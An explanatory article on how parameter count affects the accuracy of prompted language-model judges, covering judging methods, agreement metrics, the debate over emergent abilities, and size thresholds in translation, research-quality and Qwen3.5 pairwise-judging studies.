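# Model size and quality judgement: what larger parameter counts do and do not add when a prompted language model evaluates text

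## How a prompted model judges quality and how its judgements are scored

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After developers train it to follow written instructions, people can also use it to evaluate text, for example to mark essays, grade translations, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. A model that does this from a prompt alone, without training for the task, is a prompted judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with people's and found agreement above 80%, about the level at which people agreed with each other. Prompted judges have since become a default tool for evaluating machine-written text.

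Developers usually release a model in several sizes. The larger ones cost more to run, and an evaluation may call the judge tens of thousands of times, so it matters whether a bigger model gives better verdicts. Answering that requires defining "verdict", "bigger" and "better".

### Getting a judgement out of a model

A workable judging prompt can be very short:

> Below are a question and two answers, labelled A and B. Decide which answer is better. Weigh accuracy, clarity and depth, and ignore length and the order of the answers. Explain your choice in two sentences, then write A, B or TIE on the last line.

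The user pastes in the question and the answers, and a script reads the last line, which gives an overall verdict on which text is better. Zheng and colleagues used a longer prompt with the same structure. They listed six factors to weigh, asked for a short explanation before the verdict, and warned the model against being swayed by the order or length of the answers or by the assistants' names.

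The warning only partly works. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers from the same model, it reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. The tendency to choose a text because of its position in the prompt is called position bias. A common remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

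Judging texts in pairs can require many comparisons, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. Sorting algorithms can rank a list without comparing every pair, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes in its review of the field that they are of limited help because a model's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The paper also notes that pairwise comparison improves agreement with people, because each text gives the judge something to measure the other against, but makes judges more susceptible to verbosity and tone.

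The method that needs fewer calls is to show the judge one text and ask for a number, so a hundred texts need a hundred calls. But a single score can miss small differences, and it depends on the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. The choice of scale would make no difference if a model simply rescaled a fixed estimate of quality. Single scores can still be used to compare texts. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tests them on pairs by checking whether the preferred response gets the higher number.

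With either method, the prompt can include a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this for factual tasks, where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

A third method asks for no verdict at all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and so to any finished text. Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, turn that probability into a score. Their prompt describes the kind of text wanted, for instance "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text". Instead of letting the model write the summary, they feed it an existing one and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

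$$\text{GPTScore}(h) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T)$$

Here $h_t$ is the $t$-th of the text's $m$ tokens, $h_{<t}$ is everything before it, $T$ is the prompt, and $w_t$ is a weight, which Fu and colleagues set equal for all tokens. The method assumes that a good text is a probable one, given the instruction. That is plausible for fluency but less so for originality, because an unusual phrase lowers the score even when it is well chosen. The method works even for very small models because the model doesn't have to write a verdict in a set format. Fu and colleagues tried it on 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters.

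### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and preference models

Two other kinds of automatic evaluator appear in the same literature, often in the same tables. One is the fine-tuned judge, a language model trained further on examples of evaluation, which still reads a prompt and writes a verdict. Prometheus, for example, is a 13-billion-parameter evaluator trained on synthetic feedback. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Prometheus reached a correlation of 0.897 with human evaluators when given a scoring guide written for the task.

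A preference model, also called a reward model, takes in a text and outputs only a number. It learns from pairs of texts in which someone has marked one as better. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team used both a prompted judge and a preference model to train its Qwen3 models. The team prompted an earlier model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to score responses against a reference answer when there was one, and otherwise used a preference model trained on human choices.

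Results for trained evaluators do not apply to prompted ones. If a small fine-tuned judge matches a large prompted one, that is evidence about the value of training, but it does not show what the extra parameters do by themselves.

The usual bridge from pairwise choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each text $i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ at

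$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A text of strength 3 should therefore beat a text of strength 1 three times out of four. If we write $\gamma_i = e^{s_i}$, the formula becomes $1/(1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)})$, so only the difference between the scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ matters. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. In a preference model, a neural network computes $s_i$ from the text itself, so it can score texts that nobody has compared.

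The formula is also useful for ranking a fixed set of texts. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used prompted judges to make 13,952 comparisons among 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. They ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict, counted a tie as one win for each side, and fitted the strengths to get a ranking. Because each argument gets a single score, the ranking cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), so it hides any such inconsistency in the judge.

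### Parameters, total and active

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and the parameter count is the standard measure of size. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes one such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each and activates 8 experts per token in each layer. The model has 30.5 billion parameters in total, but only 3.3 billion are active for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes.

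The ratio varies a good deal, as figures from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* and *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) show:

| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 32B | 32B | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mixture of experts | 20.9B | 3.6B | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 30.5B | 3.3B | 11% |
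| Llama-4-Scout | Mixture of experts | 109B | 17B | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Mixture of experts | 235B | 22B | 9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Mixture of experts | 402B | 17B | 4% |

The two Llama 4 models have the same number of active parameters, but one has almost four times as many total parameters as the other. Neither count is quite the right one to plot judging skill against. The Qwen Team found that its mixture-of-experts base models perform about as well as its dense ones while using a fifth as many active parameters. By that rule of thumb, Qwen3-30B-A3B performs like a dense model of roughly 16 billion parameters, well above its active count and well below its total.

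Published comparisons often use total parameter counts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 judges by total parameters, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion, so part of that range comes from parameters that a model doesn't use on any given token. Dense models use all their parameters on every token, so they give the clearest evidence on size.

### What a same-family comparison holds fixed

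Comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another reveals little about the effect of size, because the two also differ in training data and method. Comparing different generations from the same developer is hardly better. The Qwen Team reports that its Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as Qwen2.5 base models of 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, so one generation improved performance roughly as much as doubling the size. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) claims a larger gain, with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 competitive with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

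Same-family comparisons are therefore preferred, because they test models from one developer and one generation that differ mainly in parameter count. These models generally share a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a basic architecture and a broad mix of training data. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the dense Qwen3 models as well suited to studying size because their parameter counts are closely spaced, whereas the Llama models it considers jump from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters.

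Models in the same family can differ in more than size. Google DeepMind trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2 trillion tokens, the 4-billion version on 4 trillion, the 12-billion version on 12 trillion and the 27-billion version on 14 trillion. The largest model was therefore trained on seven times as many tokens as the smallest, and some of its advantage may come from the additional training data.

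Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, also makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. All the Gemma 3 models were trained this way, but only some of the Qwen3 models were. The Qwen Team put its largest models through several stages of post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, including reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. For the five dense models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, it replaced most of this post-training with distillation from the 32-billion or the 235-billion model. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B therefore differ in training method as well as size.

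These differences can bias the comparison in opposite directions. Training the small models on fewer tokens makes size look more valuable than it is, while training them with a good teacher model makes it look less valuable. We can't separate these effects using released models alone. A same-family curve is therefore best read as the gain a user gets from moving to a larger model in a developer's range, which is useful to know but is not the effect of parameter count alone.

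The leading closed models cannot be compared by parameter count, because their developers do not disclose it. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* leaves the parameter rows blank for OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* does the same for GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A label such as "mini" suggests only how a model's size ranks within its range. The evidence on size therefore comes mostly from open-weight families, whose published weights anyone can download and count.

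### Measuring agreement

To score a judge, researchers compare its output with a reference label, the verdict they treat as correct, which may come from a person, another AI system or an answer key. For two-way choices, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the text that the reference label prefers. This score depends partly on how researchers handle ties and unreadable verdicts. Cao and colleagues, for example, drop pairs whose reference label is a tie and count a verdict that their software cannot read as an error, which penalises models that ignore the output format. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%, as does always choosing the second text when the order is random. Very small models come close to always choosing the second text.

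Cohen's kappa corrects for such lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often the judge and the reference use each label. Suppose the reference label is A in 50 pairs and B in the other 50, and the judge agrees with it on 75 of the 100. The agreement expected by chance is 0.50, however often the judge picks A, so $\kappa = (0.75 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.50$, which means the judge achieved half of the possible improvement over chance.

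Now suppose that the labels and the judge both favour A in 80 pairs out of 100, and that they agree on 76. Chance agreement is then $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and kappa falls to 0.25 even though raw agreement has gone up by one percentage point. This makes kappas from datasets with different balances hard to compare.

When the judge gives scores, the usual measure is a correlation. Spearman correlation asks whether two sets of scores put the texts in the same order. Without ties, it is

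$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$ and $n$ is the number of texts. If a teacher ranks four essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the result is 0.8. Pearson correlation works on the raw scores instead and measures how closely they follow a straight line.

Uniform harshness in a judge does not lower either kind of correlation. Han and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a judge that always scores 0.3 points below people, whose Pearson correlation could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 models they tested, 36 reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also passed their kappa-based test of agreement. Uniform harshness may not matter for ranking chatbots, but it does for deciding whether an essay passes.

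### Where the reference labels come from

A pairwise accuracy of 80% means different things on different tasks. On tasks with an answer key, such as arithmetic or code that must pass tests, the judge can in principle reach 100%, and each miss is a mistake.

Other tasks use expert scores. Han and colleagues had three trained annotators compare each of 1,994 answers with a correct one and award 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801, which provides a human standard for the judge. Deciding what earns half a point still takes some judgement, but a shared guide leaves less room for it.

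The remaining tasks rely only on preference. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that Zheng and colleagues set up, users put their own question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the response they prefer. They receive no guidance on what to value, and because people disagree, no judge can match every vote.

These distinctions are unclear in many datasets. Of the 17 sources that Cao and colleagues used, nine carry human preferences, two carry preferences from AI systems and six carry labels supplied by a benchmark. A benchmark label may not separate a right answer from a wrong one. In one of their examples, from the benchmark RewardBench, the question is why a second batch of pancakes browns faster. The shorter response explains that the pan is already hot. The label marks a longer response as better, which adds leftover oil and the type of pan. A judge that chose the shorter response would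 lose a point without having made a mistake.

A judge's consistency also depends on the kind of task. When Li and colleagues changed only the scoring scale, models stayed largely consistent with themselves on tasks with fairly definite criteria, such as rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. They were less consistent on open-ended quality judgements, and the drop was largest for the smaller or less capable models. The six models came from six different families, so we cannot tell from this result how much of the difference was due to size.

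## The size below which prompted judging fails

Early evidence that judging needs a minimum model size came from machine translation. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) asked nine OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to grade translations. They used four grading scales, each with and without a human reference translation, for a total of eight prompts. One scale ran from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar). The others were a similar scale with described levels, one to five stars, and five named quality classes.

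The test material was 54 sets of translations between English and German, Russian or Chinese, about 106,000 segments altogether, in which professional annotators had marked individual errors. Kocmi and Federmann averaged each judge's scores over all the segments from one translation system. They then compared the systems two at a time and counted how often the judge's averages put a pair in the same order as the human annotations:

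$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of system pairs with } \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{judge}}) = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_{\text{human}})}{\text{number of system pairs}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two systems' average scores, so guessing gives about 50%.

GPT-2 and Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, never got as far as a score. Their replies fell outside the requested range and made no sense as answers. Babbage and Curie, the next two sizes up, did reply in the right form, but their scores were close to random. Every later model did far better, as the results across the eight prompts show:

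| Judge | Mean accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 48% | 35% | 58% |
| Curie | 48% | 37% | 62% |
| Davinci-002 (GPT-3.5) | 83% | 78% | 88% |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 81% | 87% |
| Davinci-003 | 84% | 79% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83% | 62% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 88% | 91% |

The best purpose-built metric in that year's translation evaluation contest reached 85%.

Babbage and Curie failed at ranking translation systems, which is a fairly forgiving test. Each system had roughly 2,000 segments per language pair, so random errors in the individual scores mostly cancel out in the average, and a judge can rank systems well even if its scores track quality only weakly. GPT-4 gave the same score, 95, to about 60% of segments when it had no reference translation, and it still ordered 88% of the system pairs correctly. Babbage's and Curie's replies to the prompt therefore carried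 almost no information about the quality of the translations.

### Size and training changed together

Kocmi and Federmann concluded that the method works only with GPT-3.5 and larger models. That is sound advice about OpenAI's 2023 models, but it does not show that size made the difference. Fu and colleagues, who used several of the same models for GPTScore, list Ada at 350 million parameters, Babbage at 1.3 billion, Curie at 6.7 billion and their two Davinci models at 175 billion. OpenAI also changed the training between Curie and the Davinci models. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), Davinci-002 descends from a newer base model whose training data included billions of lines of source code. OpenAI then trained Davinci-003 further with reinforcement learning, using a reward model built from human comparisons.

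The models also differ in instruction training. GPT-2 had none, so it is unsurprising that it failed to answer a request for a number. The small GPT-3 models had an early form of it. Kocmi and Federmann did not test Davinci-001, which could have helped to separate the effect of size from that of model generation because it has 175 billion parameters but belongs to the older GPT-3 line.

Fu and colleagues compared models of several sizes, although they scored texts by their probability instead of asking for a verdict. On whole dialogues, which people had rated for ten qualities such as coherence and depth, the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.25 for Ada, 0.21 for Babbage, 0.29 for Curie and 0.54 for Davinci-001. Within this older line, then, there was a large gain at 175 billion parameters. But the correlation was only 0.14 for Davinci-003, which Fu and colleagues list at the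 same size. At least on this task, further training lowered the correlation for this kind of judge by more than the extra parameters had raised it.

### The same models, scored by probability

GPTScore also tests whether small models have any sense of quality at all, because it doesn't require them to understand a request or write a number. On summaries, even models of about 350 million parameters had some. The correlations below are with human ratings, and come from the version of the method that leaves out the instruction describing the wanted quality:

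| Quality | GPT-2 Medium (355M) | GPT-J-6B (6B) | OPT-350M (350M) | OPT-6.7B (6.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Coverage of content | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The two OPT models make the cleaner comparison because both come from Meta, whereas GPT-J-6B and GPT-2 come from different developers. In both pairs, multiplying the parameters by 17 or 19 brought little or no improvement in coherence and coverage, but raised consistency and fluency by between 0.06 and 0.08. ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a reference summary, beat all four models on coverage with 0.46.

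With an instruction, Babbage's and Curie's correlations on these summaries ran from 0.33 to 0.45, in line with other models of their size and well above several older automatic metrics. Fu and colleagues also tested translation, on Chinese–English material from 2020, and found Curie comparable with both 175-billion-parameter Davinci models. Yet the same model ranked translation systems no better than chance when it had to state a score. The two studies used different test sets and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that Curie had some ability to tell good translations from bad and could not express it in an answer.

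*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) offers a general account of this failure. It uses the idea of a task demand, which comes from developmental psychology and means a difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. A young child may know a word and still fail a test that requires saying it. For a language model, interpreting the question and producing the answer in the required form are similar demands.

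One of Hu and Frank's experiments comes close to judging. They gave models of several sizes pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. In the demanding version, a prompt asked the model which sentence was more grammatically correct and told it to answer 1 or 2. In the easier version, they checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. Models did worse with the prompt, and the gap was widest for those with fewer parameters and less training. The same pattern appeared in word prediction, and in two kinds of reasoning problem when the models had to produce an answer instead of choosing from given options. Hu and Frank used only one wording for each prompted task, though they cite earlier work that found similar results with three.

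*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that small models that give poor written judgements still have strong evaluative signals in their internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) covers 64 open-weight evaluators and uses a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, to predict the right verdict. The probe scored 0.846. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, it scored 0.686, against 0.507 with shuffled labels, so much of what it recovered was superficial, but not all. On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage. A probe also needs labelled examples, so it shows that the information is present in the model but not that the model can use it unaided.

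### Scoring journal articles with Gemma 3

The translation study compared models from different generations. A more controlled test of the minimum size uses Google's Gemma 3 family on a harder task, judging the quality of published research.

*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) tested one smaller model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on the titles and abstracts of 104,187 articles from 34 fields. Its scores correlated positively with a stand-in for expert ratings in every field, and the correlation was statistically significant in 30. The average correlation was 0.239, compared with 0.252 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o-mini and 0.285 for ChatGPT 4o. Thelwall concluded that the ability to evaluate research quality is not an emergent property of the largest models. Any threshold would therefore be below 27 billion parameters, but testing one smaller model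 cannot show where.

Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025) looked for the size below which prompted judging fails in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, published in *Scientometrics* in 2026. They took 500 articles from each of six health and life science fields, 2,780 in total after allowing for overlap. All came from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the British exercise in which senior academics rate submitted work from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world leading) for rigour, originality and significance. The prompt reproduced the REF's instructions to its assessors almost word for word. Each model scored every article five times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

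Trustworthy reference labels were hard to find because the REF deleted its scores for individual articles and published only departmental totals. Thelwall and Mohammadi therefore used two substitutes. The first gives each article its department's average, so if 90% of a department's papers earned four stars and 10% earned three, each counts as 3.9. This obscures differences between articles and lowers all the correlations. It could also mislead if a model gave higher scores to one department's writing style. For the second, Thelwall scored all 2,780 articles himself before the tests began. These labels are specific to each article, but they reflect the opinion of one person who is not an expert in any of the six fields. Because the two labels have different faults, a result that holds under both is more trustworthy than a result that rests on either alone.

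The main finding on size did hold under both. Within a model family, correlations were only slightly weaker for smaller models than for medium ones, but they dropped sharply for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The 4-billion model was adequate in most fields but weak in public health and biological sciences. The 12-billion model worked in all six fields, and Thelwall and Mohammadi call that size the safer minimum. Medium-sized models (roughly 24 to 32 billion parameters, plus the mixture-of-experts Llama 4 Scout) performed about as well as the cloud models tested, which included ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The finding has already shaped practice. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026), a later study of a similar kind, describes the 27-billion Gemma 3 as the obvious choice.

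Even the best combination of model and prompt in each field produced only modest correlations. Against Thelwall's own scores, these ranged from 0.36 in clinical medicine to 0.51 in agriculture, food and veterinary science. Against the departmental averages, they ranged from 0.17 to 0.54. With 500 articles, a true correlation of 0.40 can easily come out anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.47, so small differences between sizes mean little. In the main results, the 12-billion Gemma beat the 27-billion one, and a rerun of the larger model on a local computer gave a higher figure. The failure at 1 billion is too large for this noise to explain. The weakness of the 4-billion model in two fields is less certain, because both sets of labels were compared with the same model scores, so a chance error in those scores would affect both comparisons.

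Part of the drop at 1 billion parameters may also come from less training, because Google trained that model on a sixth as many tokens as the 12-billion-parameter one.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, had no clear advantage. Magistral Small, Qwen3-32B and the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored about as well as Gemma 3 27B but took 5 to 10 times as long. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that a title and abstract offer too little to reason about. Some of the reasoning went over the task repeatedly without making progress.

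Averaging five scores beat using a single one in all 16 comparisons. Thelwall's earlier study found that averaging raised the correlation by at most 2% for Gemma 3 27B, because the model gave the same score all five times for 95.7% of articles. The two findings are compatible because a comparison counts as a win for averaging however small the improvement.

### A floor that moves with the task

The minimum size depends on the judging task, so neither 4 nor 12 billion parameters is a general floor. About 4 billion were enough for the eight benchmarks in *SLMJury* (2026), which measured judges against reference verdicts. Qwen3-4B was right 87.8% of the time, less than two percentage points behind the best 14-billion judge, and Phi-4-mini, another model under 5 billion parameters, reached 88.2%.

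Below 2 billion parameters, the results are erratic. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B chose correctly on 46.3% of the pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark for judging which of two responses follows an instruction, and changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the responses swapped places. Yet the same model, one of the smallest tested in *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), had the lowest error in that comparison on one measure of how well models estimate each cited work's contribution to a paper. Estimating contributions may be easier than judging LLMBar pairs, where the wrong response can look attractive.

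The complexity of the prompt also matters. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested judges on quality and security tasks and found that extra guidance, such as worked examples of the judging process, improved most models of 14 billion parameters or more, but most smaller ones could not make use of it. Larger models can also make mistakes with complicated prompts. When Thelwall and Mohammadi added four scored articles to the prompt as examples, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters in total, sometimes scored all five articles instead of only the one it was asked to score.

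### Sudden ability or pass/fail measurement

Both the translation results and the drop at the 1-billion-parameter Gemma seem to reflect abilities that appear only above a certain size. The usual term for such abilities, "emergent", comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Performance stays near random up to some scale, then rises well above random. GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, models stayed at chance until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion.

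Wei and colleagues give an example that bears directly on judging, a 2022 experiment in which training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only far larger ones. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 now follows the REF's long instructions well enough to be useful in most fields. Wei and colleagues had warned that the scale at which an ability appears can fall with better data or training. They also mention that other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

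Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the jumps usually come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that a model's chance of getting one token right improves smoothly with its parameter count $N$, and that an answer counts only if all $L$ of its tokens are right. Then

$$\text{Accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}$$

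where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative, so that the expression in brackets, the chance of getting one token right, rises with size. If three models have per-token chances of 60%, 80% and 95%, they get a five-token answer fully right 8%, 33% and 77% of the time. Steady progress on tokens looks like a leap in answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family. When they kept the models' answers but gave credit for each correct digit, scores rose steadily with model size instead of jumping suddenly. When they kept the strict measure but used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

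Wei and colleagues had already considered a version of this argument and called it incomplete at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues count multiple-choice scoring as all-or-nothing too, since a small shift in probability can flip the choice. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps on two multiple-choice exams even when the score is the probability of the right answer. The jumps came when the model's pre-training loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

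The emergence view predicts that Babbage and Curie should look incompetent in the translation study however we measure them, while the measurement view predicts a weak signal that the test was too coarse to detect. GPTScore supports the measurement view. The test was coarse, since Babbage's accuracy ranged from 35% to 58% depending on the prompt, and a true accuracy of 53% would be hard to detect within that range. A judge must also complete several steps (read the scale, compare the texts, write a valid number), and gradual improvement on each can combine to produce a sharp rise in overall performance. However, GPTScore changed the task as well as the measure. A proper test in Schaeffer and colleagues' sense would keep the small models' replies and score them in a more graded way.

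The journal-article results fit the measurement view less neatly. Spearman correlation isn't a pass/fail measure, since it rises with every improvement in the ordering, yet the 1-billion-parameter Gemma still did much worse. The measurement view could still be right, because a model that writes "3 stars" for nearly everything loses detail before any correlation is calculated, and the probabilities it assigned to the other scores might still rank the articles. The family also has no model between 1 and 4 billion parameters, so a steep but smooth curve would look exactly like a jump.

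If the threshold depends on pre-training loss, there is no fixed minimum number of parameters. A small model trained on more or better data can reach a loss that once required a much larger model, which would explain why the minimum size for usable judging has fallen since 2023. But a threshold in loss would not explain why Qwen3-1.7B fails on one judging task and does well on another, since its pre-training loss is the same for both.

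## How accuracy changes with size within one model family

Cao and colleagues give the most detailed evidence, for a single model family, of how much accuracy further parameters add once a model is large enough to judge at all. They tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, and 14 other models on the same judging task.

### Seven sizes of Qwen3.5

The collection holds 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, which cover chat, summarisation, instruction following and benchmarks for testing evaluators. Each of the 21 judges chose the better response in every pair. The judges also compared the responses on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and correctness, to show what drives their choices. After dropping the 3,092 tied pairs, Cao and colleagues split each source, using 75% of the remaining pairs to adapt judges to the labels and 25% for testing.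 The accuracies below are for the unadapted judges on the 11,765 test pairs.

Because the seven sizes are unevenly spaced, it helps to convert each step into a gain per doubling:

$$\text{gain per doubling} = \frac{A_2 - A_1}{\log_2(N_2/N_1)}$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the accuracies of the smaller and larger models, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are their parameter counts. Going from 9 to 27 billion parameters, which is 1.58 doublings, raised accuracy by 4.05 points, or 2.6 points per doubling.

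| Total parameters | Active parameters | Accuracy, all test pairs | Gain per doubling of total (points) | Average over 6 benchmark-labelled sources | Average over 11 preference-labelled sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8B | 47.9% | – | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| 2B | 2B | 59.3% | 8.6 | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| 4B | 4B | 63.8% | 4.5 | 74.9% | 60.1% |
| 9B | 9B | 66.7% | 2.5 | 77.4% | 62.7% |
| 27B | 27B | 70.8% | 2.6 | 82.1% | 66.8% |
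| 122B | 10B | 69.0% | −0.8 | 82.2% | 64.4% |
| 397B | 17B | 69.1% | 0.1 | 82.2% | 64.5% |

The first doublings are worth far more than the later ones, and after 27 billion parameters the gains stop.

The smallest judges have a severe position bias. Cao and colleagues ran each comparison of separate qualities twice, with the responses in both orders, and the 0.8-billion and 2-billion models picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. Only 16.5% of the smaller model's comparisons, and 10.6% of the larger one's, gave the same definite answer in both orders, compared with 27% to 64% for the other 19 judges. The 2-billion model was no less biased than the 0.8-billion one, yet it chose the right response 59.3% of the time, while the smaller model did slightly worse than chance. The researchers asked for the overall verdict in only one order, so any position bias in it goes uncorrected.

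### Testing the plateau

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop after 27 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-27B made the same overall choice as another judge on about 80% of pairs, averaged over the other judges. If two judges differ on a share $d$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20}{11{,}765}} \approx 0.004$$

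or 0.4 percentage points. The 1.75-point drop from 27 to 122 billion is more than four times that. The difference of 0.1 points between the two largest models is well within the noise.

A more serious doubt is whether total parameter count is the right measure of size. The two largest Qwen3.5 models are mixtures of experts and use only 10 and 17 billion parameters for each token. If we sort the seven models by active parameters instead, accuracy rises at every step (47.9, 59.3, 63.8, 66.7, 69.0, 69.1 and 70.8), and the plateau and the drop disappear.

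Interpolating between the dense 9-billion and 27-billion models suggests that both of the large models judge about as well as a dense model of 17 billion parameters would. That is the 397-billion model's active count, so its other 380 billion parameters seem to have added nothing to its judging. The Qwen Team's rule of thumb from the previous generation, five times the active count, would instead make the two models equivalent to dense models of 50 and 85 billion parameters. If the dense trend had continued to those sizes, they would have scored about 73% and 75%. The large models therefore fall short of the dense trend under that rule, but not when only their active parameters are counted.

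The choice of test pairs may also favour the 27-billion model. Cao and colleagues screened the collection using those of Qwen3.5-27B's own judgements that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. Such screening tends to remove pairs on which that model wavers, where it would probably score close to chance. Suppose the screen removed a tenth of the original pairs, and that the 27-billion model would have got 50% of them right and the 122-billion model 60%. The 27-billion model's lead on the unscreened pairs would then have been 0.6 points instead of 1.8. However, Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, which played no part in the screening, both scored 71.6%. Models of around 30 billion parameters can evidently beat the 397-billion Qwen3.5 without that advantage, although these two come from other generations or families.

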